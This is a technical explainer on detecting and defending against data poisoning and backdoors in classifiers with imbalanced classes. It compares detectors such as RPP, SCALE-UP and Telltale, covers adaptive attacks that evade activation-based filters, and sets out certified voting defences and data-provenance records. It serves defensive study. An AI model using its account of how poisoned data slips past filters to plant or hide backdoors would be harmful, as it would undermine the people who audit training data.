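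To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, the detector fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the margins of the other classes. It then calculates

p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1),

where r is the largest margin, K is the number of classes and H(r) is the share of the fitted curve below r. The exponent allows for the fact that the largest of many values will be high by chance. With ten classes and a 5% limit, r has to exceed 99.4% of the curve. With 100 classes, it has to exceed 99.95%.

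On CIFAR-10, the detector found between 77% and 100% of the backdoored models for each of ten kinds of attack, without using any clean images. It was less effective against clean-label backdoors when little of the data was poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, it found one in ten of the backdoored models, although the backdoor itself worked only 11% of the time.

The detector relies on clean classes having similar margins, and imbalance can make those margins differ. It flagged none of the clean models trained on two balanced image collections with 100 or more classes, but 10% of those trained on traffic signs. The researchers suspect that uneven class sizes caused these false alarms, which fits the false alarms in their experiment with an enlarged truck class.

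In that experiment, they trained models both normally and with reweighted sampling, which draws examples from small classes more often. They point out that developers commonly use reweighting on imbalanced data, so a model trained on such data won't always be as biased as the class counts suggest.

Reweighting could also cause a false alarm. To give a class of 50 the same weight as a class of 5,000, each of its images has to appear 100 times as often in training. If all 50 have the same background, the model will be trained repeatedly on that background with one label, much as it would be on a trigger. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because its smaller classes each had 1,000 images. The paper does warn that a feature shared by nearly all of a class's examples can act as an "intrinsic" backdoor, which is hard to distinguish from a planted one.

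### Attempts to reduce the false alarms

Spiking neural networks pass information in brief pulses. The 2025 detector for these networks uses the electrical charge that builds up in their final neurons instead of the logits. The original detector found few backdoors in them, partly because pulse counts show less about how strongly a model favours a class. The new detector found at least 90% of the backdoored models in every test.

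*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* reports no effect from imbalance, though it describes only mild imbalance as practical. The paper's detector flagged 10% to 20% of clean models at its usual setting. On one dataset, a stricter setting cut that rate from 20% to 10% without missing any more backdoors.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes another refinement of *MM-BD* that uses some clean images from each class. Across the paper's experiments, this version detected more backdoors and raised fewer false alarms than the other detectors. However, a lower overall false positive rate doesn't show that a detector can tell a poisoned class from a naturally large one.

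*Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023), a later paper by three of the *MM-BD* researchers, limits a trained model's activations so that no class can have an extreme margin. This weakened backdoors and also reduced the harm that imbalance does to clean models. A defender can therefore use the method without knowing whether an attacker or an uneven dataset produced the large margin.

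## Does scoring each example separately work on imbalanced data?

Scoring each example separately finds more poison on imbalanced data than clustering a class's activations, but it can still flag many clean examples. These methods alter an example slightly, or follow it through training, and measure how the model responds. The score doesn't use class sizes directly, but imbalance biases the model that produces it, and the defender still has to choose a threshold.

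### Brightening an image

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a backdoored model usually keeps assigning a triggered image to the target class when every pixel is made brighter, while its predictions for clean images tend to change. The method makes five copies of an image by multiplying its pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capped at the maximum brightness. The score is the share of copies that the model gives the same label as the original, so four matching copies give a score of 0.8. The defender flags images that score above a threshold.

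Clean images keep their predicted label more often in some classes than in others, which causes false alarms. A second version of SCALE-UP therefore uses 100 clean images from each class to measure the usual scores for that class, and adjusts new scores accordingly. On CIFAR-10, which is balanced, this raised the chance that a random poisoned image scored higher than a random clean one only slightly, from 92.8% to 93.3% averaged over six attacks. On the skin-lesion collection HAM10000, the adjustment would need 100 trusted images of dermatofibroma, and the whole collection has only 115 images of that condition.

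Imbalance can make false alarms much more common. Because the model favours the largest class, it may keep assigning a clean image to that class however bright the image gets. On imbalanced MNIST digits, Lin and colleagues found that SCALE-UP's false positive rate (FPR) rose from 17.5% at an imbalance ratio of 2 to 84.3% at a ratio of 100. At that ratio, it caught every poisoned image, but only because it flagged most of the dataset. At a ratio of 200, it flagged almost nothing, clean or poisoned.

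### Adding random noise

Lin and colleagues designed their own detector, randomized probability perturbation (RPP), for imbalanced data. It works as follows:

1. Train a preliminary model on the untrusted data, for long enough to learn any backdoor.
2. Make several copies of each example and add different random noise to each copy. Most of the experiments used three copies.
3. For each copy, find the largest change in the probability of any class, then average these changes over the copies.
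4. Do the same for a calibration set of trusted clean examples, and use their scores to set a threshold.
5. Flag every untrusted example that scores at or below the threshold.

With J copies, the score is

score(x) = (1/J) Σ_j max_k |p_k(x) − p_k(x + ε_j)|,

where p_k is the model's probability for class k and ε_j is the noise added to copy j. Suppose a model gives an image a 90% probability of being a cat, and gives three noisy copies 50%, 70% and 60%. If no other class's probability changes by more, the score is the average of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.3.

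Poisoned images should have lower scores because the model responds so strongly to the trigger that a little noise rarely changes its prediction. The model recognises a cat in a clean image by features such as ears and fur, which noise can obscure more easily. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the model still assigned 94% of triggered images to the target class after Lin and colleagues added noise at their usual level.

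The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which sets limits by ranking new examples among trusted ones. The defender chooses an error rate α, such as 5%, and sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position α(n + 1), rounded up. With α = 5% and 100 calibration examples, that is the sixth-lowest score. If a new clean example is like the calibration examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of scoring at or below the threshold is 6/101, or about 5.9%.

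This lets the threshold adjust to the model's bias. It was about 0.5 for balanced data but only 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200, probably because a model that strongly favours one class hardly changes its predictions when noise is added.

### How the methods compare

Lin and colleagues tested RPP and 12 other defences at imbalance ratios of 1, 2, 10, 100 and 200. For the results below, which are for CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, they kept all 5,000 images in the attacker's target class and cut the other nine classes to equal, smaller sizes. ASSET uses trusted data to train a model that has high loss (prediction error) on poisoned examples. IBD-PSC resembles SCALE-UP, but scales the model's parameters instead of the image's pixels. Each entry gives the true positive rate (TPR), then the FPR.

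| Method | Ratio 1 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 29.7% / 5.3% | 0.1% / 0% |
| ASSET | 89.9% / 17.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 3.3% |
| SCALE-UP | 100% / 19.3% | 90.7% / 45.3% | 67.3% / 54.1% |
| IBD-PSC | 99.4% / 4.5% | 85.4% / 12.0% | 51.7% / 17.8% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 100% / 9.2% | 83.3% / 14.3% |

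Activation clustering, spectral signatures and ASSET mostly failed by missing poison. At a ratio of 200, activation clustering flagged nothing, so a defender who looked only at the number of alarms would think the dataset was clean. SCALE-UP mostly failed by flagging clean images. At the same ratio, it flagged 67% of poisoned images and 54% of clean ones, only slightly better than flagging images at random.

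The comparison may be a little unfair to the older methods. Lin and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers without adjusting them for imbalance. RPP also used 100 trusted images, whereas activation clustering needs none.

RPP was less reliable against other attacks. Across ten kinds of trigger, its TPR was between 89% and 99% on balanced data, but between 52% and 100% at a ratio of 100. At a ratio of 200, it ranged from 42% to 83%, and RPP missed more than half of the poisoned images in two of the attacks. In a separate test at a ratio of 200, training the preliminary model for 100 passes through the data instead of 20 raised the share of patch-trigger images RPP caught from 72% to 84%.

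Lin and colleagues also tested RPP on naturally imbalanced data from ten randomly chosen species in the wildlife collection iNaturalist. With the patch trigger, RPP caught 81.1% of poisoned images and flagged 18.7% of clean ones. Across six attacks, it caught 75% to 87% of poisoned images and flagged 11% to 24% of clean ones. This is useful evidence from real data, but ten species can't represent the collection's 8,142, and the paper doesn't give the subset's imbalance ratio.

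Even RPP's best result in the table would leave a defender with a lot of work. Suppose 0.3% of a dataset is poisoned, a rate that Lin and colleagues used in several experiments. With a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 9.2%, the precision is

0.003 / (0.003 + 0.997 × 0.092) = 3.2%.

About 31 of every 32 flagged images would be clean. Deleting every flagged image would remove the backdoor's training examples, but a person checking the flagged images by hand would mostly see clean ones.

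### Why does RPP flag more clean images than its guarantee allows?

Lin and colleagues state that RPP's false positive rate is at most α + 1/(n + 1). For α = 5% and 100 calibration images, this bound is about 6%. But with these settings, they report rates of up to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on TinyImageNet, which has more classes.

Some of this could be chance. The theorem is worded as if it covered every calibration set, but the proof works out an average over all the sets a defender might draw. A particular set of 100 images can have unusually high scores, which makes the threshold too high. If the threshold is the k-th lowest score, the variance of the FPR is

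k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

With k = 6 and n = 100, the standard deviation of the FPR is 2.3 percentage points. About one calibration set in twenty would give an FPR above 10%, but the chance of an FPR above 29% is less than one in a hundred million. The reported rates are also averages over several runs, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

Lin and colleagues also tested the limit separately. They set aside 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, drew some for calibration, and measured the FPR on the rest, repeating this 300 times. With 100 calibration images and α = 5%, they report that the 95th percentile of the FPR was between 4.0% and 5.5%, depending on the imbalance ratio. This is below the 6% limit, but the formula implies a 95th percentile of about 10%, so the reported figures look more like averages.

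That test also avoids two problems that could arise in practice, because its calibration and test images came from the same pool. One is a difference in class mix between the calibration set and the dataset. Suppose a dataset has one class of 5,000 images and nine of 50, but the calibration set has ten images from each class. If images in the largest class have the lowest scores, the sixth-lowest calibration score comes from only ten images of that class, so RPP would flag on average 6/11 of the class, or about half of the whole dataset. A calibration set with the same class mix as the dataset would have about 92 images from the largest class, and the average FPR would return to about 6%.

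The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. When Lin and colleagues gave the calibration set the same class mix as the training data, the highest FPR for the patch trigger was 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on TinyImageNet. But the rates in their main comparison on CIFAR-10 were nearly as low, at 14.3% or less, and the paper is unclear about that calibration set's class mix. A difference in class mix also can't explain high rates when both sets are balanced, such as the 18.3% FPR on balanced CIFAR-10 with one model design.

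The other problem is that the preliminary model trains on the images RPP inspects but not on the calibration images. A model is often more confident about images it has trained on, so noise may change its predictions for them less. Clean training images would then score lower than the calibration images and cause extra false alarms. However, on balanced CIFAR-10, the FPR fell from 9.8% after 20 passes through the data to 4.5% after 100, which counts against this explanation because more training should have strengthened the effect. A defender could remove the difference by training the preliminary model on the calibration images too.

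Class mix seems the most likely reason the FPR exceeds the limit on imbalanced data. Tied scores could also push it over the limit. If 30% of clean images scored exactly zero, the sixth-lowest calibration score would almost certainly be zero, and RPP would flag all 30%. But ties should also have raised the FPR in the test with 1,000 set-aside images, and they apparently didn't. The high rates on balanced data remain unexplained.

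RPP has a second guarantee, which concerns poisoned images. The paper says that RPP is certain to catch a triggered image if the size of the trigger is at least

σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p_t)).

Here σ is the amount of noise, p is the model's probability for the target class on the triggered image, and ζ is the detection threshold. p_t is an upper limit on how often the model assigns noisy copies of the untriggered image to the target class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve.

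The proof shows only that a triggered image's score can't be below a certain value, which falls as the trigger gets larger. So any triggered image that scores low enough for RPP to flag must have a trigger of at least the stated size, but an image with a trigger that large won't necessarily score low enough. Noise could stop a large trigger from working, which would give the image a high score. The proof as written therefore doesn't guarantee RPP's detection rates, which are experimental results.

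### Following an example through training

A different method, Telltale, had a much lower FPR in its developers' own tests and needs no trusted data. Telltale, which Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) present in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, records how the model's loss on each example changes during training. Learning a trigger differs from learning to recognise ordinary images, so the losses of poisoned examples may fluctuate differently.

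The differences are hard to see in the raw losses. Telltale keeps only the losses from after the model has mostly finished learning, and a small neural network compresses each example's losses into fewer numbers. A Fourier transform then separates slow fluctuations from fast ones. Finally, DBSCAN, a clustering method, finds dense groups of examples and treats the rest as outliers.

DBSCAN doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance, so it can keep a clean dataset in a single group. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with k-means, which activation clustering also uses, and set the number of groups to two, the method wrongly flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

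On balanced CIFAR-10, Telltale found between 97.2% and 99.9% of the images poisoned with four common triggers and wrongly flagged at most 0.23% of the clean images. On a clean version of the dataset, it wrongly flagged 1.24%, or about 620 of 50,000 images. ASSET flagged 37% of the same clean dataset.

Gao and colleagues did test Telltale on imbalanced data, but the imbalance was fairly mild.

| Dataset | Class sizes | Imbalance ratio | TPR | FPR |
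|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 250 to 2,250 | 9 | 99.15% | 0.18% |
| Questions sorted by type | 86 to 1,250 | 15 | 95.44% | 0.38% |

If the traffic-sign rates also held at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, about 62% of the flagged images would be poisoned, compared with about 3% for RPP. But many of the defences that Lin and colleagues tested did well on mildly imbalanced data and badly at an imbalance ratio of 100. They didn't test Telltale, so these studies don't show which method would do better under severe imbalance.

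### How a low false positive rate can erase a rare class

An overall FPR doesn't show which classes lose examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with a ratio of 100, the dataset had one class of 5,000 images and nine of 50. An FPR of 9.2% means losing about 500 clean images, more than the 450 in all nine small classes combined. Those 500 could all come from the largest class, which would lose a tenth of its images, probably with little harm. They could also include every image in the small classes, leaving the next model only one class to learn.

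Lin and colleagues don't report RPP's FPR for each class, though they warn that an unrepresentative calibration set could cause uneven false alarms. It is hard to predict which classes would be most affected. Images in the largest class may have low scores because the model is biased towards that class. But RPP doesn't use an example's given label, so a clean image from a rare class could also score low if the model confidently misclassifies it as the largest class.

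Telltale's much lower rates could also mean serious losses for rare classes. An FPR of 1.24% on HAM10000 would remove about 124 images, more than the entire dermatofibroma class. On the question dataset, an FPR of 0.38% would remove about 21 examples, a quarter of the smallest class if they all came from it. The false positives could be concentrated in rare classes because models usually misclassify those more often, and in two of the CIFAR-10 tests, the model had misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged.

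*Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that another filter, EPIc, removed examples from under-represented groups as well as poison. The trained models then did worse on those groups, especially on a dataset of celebrity faces. Overall accuracy understated the damage because the groups made up so little of the data.

A defender can limit this damage by testing each removal before accepting it. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes a method that looks for suspects separately in each subgroup of each class. It removes a possible set of poisoned examples from one subgroup, retrains the model, and measures the result on clean validation data. This helps find the subgroup with the most poison and avoids removing suspects from every subgroup at once. For a very rare class, though, the validation data may contain too few examples to show any harm from the removal.

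### A separate threshold for each class

A more direct protection is to set a separate threshold for each class, using only trusted examples of that class. If α is 5% for every class, a clean dermatofibroma has about the same chance of removal as a clean mole. The class mix of the calibration set also no longer matters, because the defender never compares examples across classes.

The difficulty is finding enough trusted examples. Even if the check flags only examples that score below all n trusted examples in their class, it flags a new clean example with probability 1/(n + 1).

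| Trusted examples in the class | Lowest average FPR |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

For an average FPR of 5%, each class needs at least 19 trusted examples. iNaturalist's 8,142 species would need about 155,000 trusted photographs, but some species have only two training photographs. Even 19 may be too few, since about one in 22 sets of that size would give its class an FPR above 15%. A defender with fewer than 19 examples for a class could leave it unfiltered, but an attacker could then target it freely.

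Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, describe a similar trade-off in a different task, where a model lists every plausible label for a photograph. One threshold for all classes gives short lists that often leave out rare species. Separate thresholds include the rare species but make the lists extremely long. One of their solutions is a weighted average of the two:

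threshold for class k = w · (class k's own threshold) + (1 − w) · (shared threshold).

A poisoning defence could use the same formula, with a larger w for classes that have more trusted examples. The shared threshold would make the estimate for a rare class more stable, but the class would lose some of the protection of its own threshold.

For classes with no trusted examples, *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) uses the parameters of the classifier's final layer to estimate how far a class's threshold should be from the shared one. It learns this relationship from classes that have trusted examples, and it still helped when only 100 of 1,000 classes had them. This method would be riskier in a poisoning defence, because the attack may have changed the final layer.

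Rare classes also make it hard to check whether any of these thresholds work. Octadion and colleagues measured how often the correct label passed the threshold in the worst-performing class. With fewer than about 35 test examples per class, they couldn't demonstrate an improvement even when they set the thresholds using the test labels.

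## What survives an attacker who knows the defence?

Few filters still work well once an attacker designs the poison to get past them. Limiting how much any one example can affect the model is more dependable, but it usually protects rare classes the least.

A filter that removes every poisoned example in a test may only be good at catching attackers who weren't trying to hide. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed how misleading such a test can be. They studied five filters for simple linear classifiers. Each filter discards the 5% of examples in each class that look most unusual by one measure:

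- distance from the class average
- distance from the class average along the line between the two classes
- loss under a model trained on all the data
- distance from the main directions in which the data vary
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour

None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters. They then designed three attacks to evade the filters, each adding at most 3% to the training data. The spam classifier's error on Enron emails rose from 3% to 24%, and error on IMDB film reviews rose from 12% to 29%. An attack counted as a success only if it did serious damage against each of the five filters used alone.

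The filters failed on the Enron data even though discarding 5% of each class removes about 213 emails, more than the roughly 124 the attacker could add.

Koh and colleagues explain that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker can choose all the poisoned examples together so that each one looks normal. Poisoned examples don't need a high loss either. The attackers in their study had unusual advantages, since they knew the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test set. The filters ran without human review, and a person might have noticed that some of the poisoned emails made no sense.

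### Activations that don't separate

A neural network's activations can mislead a defender in the same way. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SCAn all assume that poisoned and clean examples of a class have different activations. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed two backdoor attacks that aim to reduce this difference and require no control over training. They tested the three filters and SPECTRE, a later method related to spectral signatures, on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images in the target class. The table compares an ordinary patch trigger with their adaptive version.

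| Filter | Ordinary patch: poison removed | Adaptive patch: poison removed | Adaptive patch: attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98% | 10% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0% | 94.8% |

Filtering barely helped against the adaptive attack, which succeeded 97.5% of the time without any filter. SPECTRE had removed at least 96% of the poison in all six ordinary attacks that Qi and colleagues tried, so testing it on those alone would have made it look nearly perfect.

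Counting labels wouldn't reliably detect the attack either. If the clean counts varied by chance, the attack's 150 images would shift the target class's count by about two standard errors. At a false positive rate of 1%, even the best possible test of the counts would catch the attack only about 37% of the time.

The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned images. Even with 150, the researchers found a slight difference between the poisoned and clean activations when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the line that best separated the two groups. A better filter might be able to use that difference.

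### What have evaluations found since?

Many defences still haven't been tested against an attacker who knows about them. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% covered such an attacker. Most of the papers also left out how the defence behaves when there is no attack, when any alarm is a false positive.

Abad and colleagues then retested 15 defences in more than 3,000 experiments. The next table shows averages for three of them on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Meta-Sift is designed to pick out a clean subset of the data before training.

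| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41% | 95% | 69% |
| SCALE-UP | 49% | 84% | 62% |
| Meta-Sift | 8% | 68% | 13% |

Meta-Sift kept attack success low at the lower poisoning rate, but the resulting models were nearly useless. The ranking of defences changed completely on the much larger ImageNet dataset, where only Meta-Sift worked well. Attack success there was about 1% or less, and accuracy was roughly 66% to 80%.

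The researchers used each defence's default settings, which probably made some look worse than they could be. But they also used five published attacks instead of designing one for each defence, so a well-informed attacker might do more damage. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks weaken SCAn and two detectors that examine individual inputs. RPP has a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't ensure that RPP will catch a given trigger.

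### Testing what new data do to the model

A defender can instead measure whether training on an example makes the model worse, regardless of what the example looks like. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues proposed such a defence, Reject on Negative Impact, alongside their attacks on the SpamBayes filter. To test an email, the defender draws 20 training emails and 50 validation emails from the existing collection, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new email, then compares their mistakes on the 50. The defender does this five times with different draws and rejects the email if it causes too many extra mistakes on average.

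This worked in a small test against dictionary attacks, which send spam full of common words so that the filter starts to block legitimate mail. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, whereas ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those numbers caught every attack email and raised no false alarms.

The test failed against attacks meant to block one particular future email, because the damage didn't show up on existing emails. It should also miss many backdoors, because their effects won't show up on a validation set that lacks the trigger.

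Computation is another problem. With five draws per email, checking 10,000 emails means training at least 50,000 small filters. That may be practical for a spam filter that learns from 20 emails, but not for a large neural network. Testing emails in batches of 100 would cut this to about 500 filters, but rejecting a batch could then discard 99 good emails along with one bad one.

Class imbalance makes overall accuracy a poor measure of harm. A validation set of 1,000 images with the same mix as the skin-lesion collection HAM10000 would have about 670 ordinary moles and 11 dermatofibromas. A poisoned batch that made the model misclassify every dermatofibroma would lower accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. At an accuracy of 85%, that is about one standard error, although testing the models trained with and without the batch on the same images removes some of the noise.

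The test could also reject good data. Suppose a clean batch of dermatofibromas helps the model recognise six more of the 11 but causes it to misclassify ten more moles. Overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points, so the defender might reject the batch, even though the average accuracy across the seven classes, weighted equally, would rise by about 7.6 points.

A defender can avoid this mistake by checking each class separately, but 11 images give a very rough estimate, because each one shifts it by about nine percentage points. A validation set with 100 dermatofibromas would use up most of the 115 in the collection. Nelson and colleagues didn't have this problem, because half of their emails were spam.

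### Voting among models trained on separate data

Partition aggregation offers a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the method:

1. Choose a number of parts, k, and a fixed rule that assigns each example to one of them using only the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. To classify a new input, ask every model for a label and choose the one with the most votes.

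Inserting or removing one training example changes only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, with 160 voting for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 30 for other classes. The most damaging single change moves a vote from "cat" to "dog", which shrinks the lead of 100 by two. After r such changes, the votes are

160 − r for "cat" and 60 + r for "dog".

After 49 changes, "cat" still wins by 111 to 109. After 50, the two are tied at 110. A fixed rule breaks ties, so the answer can withstand 50 changes if the rule favours "cat" and 49 if it favours "dog". In general, the guaranteed number is

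(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and inserts a new one, possibly in a different part. The lead of 100 therefore covers only about 25 altered or relabelled examples. If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can assign examples to parts by their content alone. Each flipped label then affects one part, and the guarantee covers about 50 flipped labels.

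*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also applies to backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't work on models trained without poison. But the guarantee is only that poison won't change the result of the vote, so the guaranteed answer can be wrong if the models would have been wrong without poison.

The method can greatly reduce accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The last column of the next table shows how many insertions or removals could be made with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

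| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model, on average | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, the vote was right on fewer than half of the images even without an attack, so there is no figure to report. A guarantee against nine changes covers only 0.018% of that dataset, so an attacker could easily exceed it without noticeably changing the label counts.

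Voting does much better when the attacker can only flip labels, because the models can first learn features from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's vote on CIFAR-10 was 89% accurate and withstood 392 flipped labels.

### Why voting fails rare classes

When a defender trains a separate model on each part of a dataset, a rare class may have too few examples to reach most of the models. With 250 parts, 50 examples can reach at most 50 models, and random assignment would reach about 45 because some parts get several examples. The other roughly 205 models would be trained without the class and couldn't vote for it.

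Suppose all 45 models correctly classify a new example of the rare class, but 150 of the others classify it as an ordinary mole. "Mole" wins by 105 votes, so the wrong answer is guaranteed to stay the same after up to 52 changes to the training data.

Using fewer parts helps the rare class but weakens the guarantee for everyone. With 25 parts, each model sees two of the 50 examples on average, but even a unanimous vote can withstand only 12 changes. More generally, if a model needs m examples of a class to recognise it, a class of n_k examples can supply about n_k/m models. The guarantee for that class is then at most about

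n_k / (2m).

If m is 5, this gives about 11 changes for the 115 dermatofibromas in HAM10000 and about 670 for its 6,705 moles. The median over all test images would not show this difference, because only 1.1% of them are dermatofibromas.

The defender can't count the examples of each class and divide them evenly among the parts, because one added example could then move many others into different parts, which would break the guarantee. Giving rare classes more weight during training can help only models whose training data includes those classes.

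*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes a related problem in voting methods that train on small random samples. Each model tends to predict the most common class in its own sample. Because that class varies between samples, the votes are split, which lowers accuracy and weakens the guarantee. The paper uses weighting to reduce this effect. It also suggests treating data known to be clean separately. For example, a defender with 50 trusted dermatofibroma examples could give all 50 to every model without weakening the guarantee, because the attacker can't change them.

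### Newer guarantees

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models. Further changes to the voting may not improve it much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learning method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Stronger guarantees would then come mainly from better ways to learn from a few examples, which should also help rare classes.

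Another approach is to measure how hard each model is to mislead. The standard guarantee assumes that one change is always enough to flip a model's vote, but some votes need many more. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels must be flipped to move each model's vote to each other class, then finds the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's result.

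For one kind of model on CIFAR-10, this guaranteed robustness to a median of 219 flipped labels with ten parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. Ten parts would be much better for a rare class, since 50 examples would give each model five on average. However, more parts were better with some training settings. Levine and Feizi had also reached 392 flips with 1,000 parts, using different models.

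Mohgaonkar and colleagues also calculated a guarantee for a single model trained on the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, it still covered some correct answers after 1,000 labels, or 2% of the training set, were flipped. These guarantees cover only label flipping, and the most precise ones are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that their models work like a weighted vote among training examples, with more weight for those that resemble the new input. A class of 5,000 examples can contribute 100 times as many votes as a class of 50, so imbalance could cause the rare class to be outvoted here too, much as it is in deep k-NN.

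Dividing a dataset into parts can greatly reduce accuracy when few examples are labelled. On a network of linked research papers, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that accuracy without an attack fell to just over 20% with 100 parts. The paper's own method restored it to between 70% and 80% in most cases. When an attacker could change both labels and links, the data supported only about ten parts, and ordinary voting could guarantee almost nothing against even one change.

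*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends partition voting to text by treating each choice of the next token as a classification. Some tokens are far more common than others, so rare tokens may have the same problem as rare classes.

### Records of where data came from

A record of data origin lists who supplied each example, who labelled it and when. A defender can use it to test and remove data by source, which can work even when the poisoned examples look normal and the label counts haven't changed.

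Suppose 50 people each labelled 20 of the spam-filter company's 1,000 emails. One of them is an attacker who marked 20 spam emails as legitimate, while the others mislabelled 2% of their emails by accident. If the company checks 250 emails at random without knowing who labelled them, it should find about five of the attacker's false labels and about five honest mistakes. It couldn't tell them apart, and about 15 of the attacker's labels would still be in the dataset.

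If the company records who labelled each email, it can check five from each person. This is the same amount of work, but all five of the attacker's labels will be wrong, while an honest person has about a 0.4% chance of making two or more mistakes in five. The company can then recheck or remove all 20 of the attacker's emails and keep everyone else's.

Records of who supplied each example can also strengthen the other defences or reduce the computation they need. Testing the effect of removing each person's emails takes 50 rounds of retraining instead of 1,000. In partition aggregation, the defender can put all of a person's examples in the same part, using a rule that depends only on who supplied them. One person can then change only one vote, however many examples they add or alter. A lead of 160 votes to 60 would withstand about 50 malicious people instead of 50 changed examples.

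That protection fails if one attacker can open 100 accounts, so the company needs a way to verify contributors' identities. The protection can also make imbalance worse. If one clinic supplied every example of dermatofibroma, only one model would be trained on examples of the condition.

A record must describe the data themselves, not just where they were found. When an attacker buys an expired web domain, as in the LAION-400M example, the address stays the same but the images behind it can change. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Hashes calculated when the dataset was first assembled would reveal the change, but not poison that was already there.

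Label frequencies don't affect any of these records, so a defender doesn't have to suspect a source just because it supplies an unusual class. But deleting a source can still erase a class. If a clinic that supplied most of the dermatofibromas turned out to have some false labels, it would be safer to recheck its images than to delete them all.
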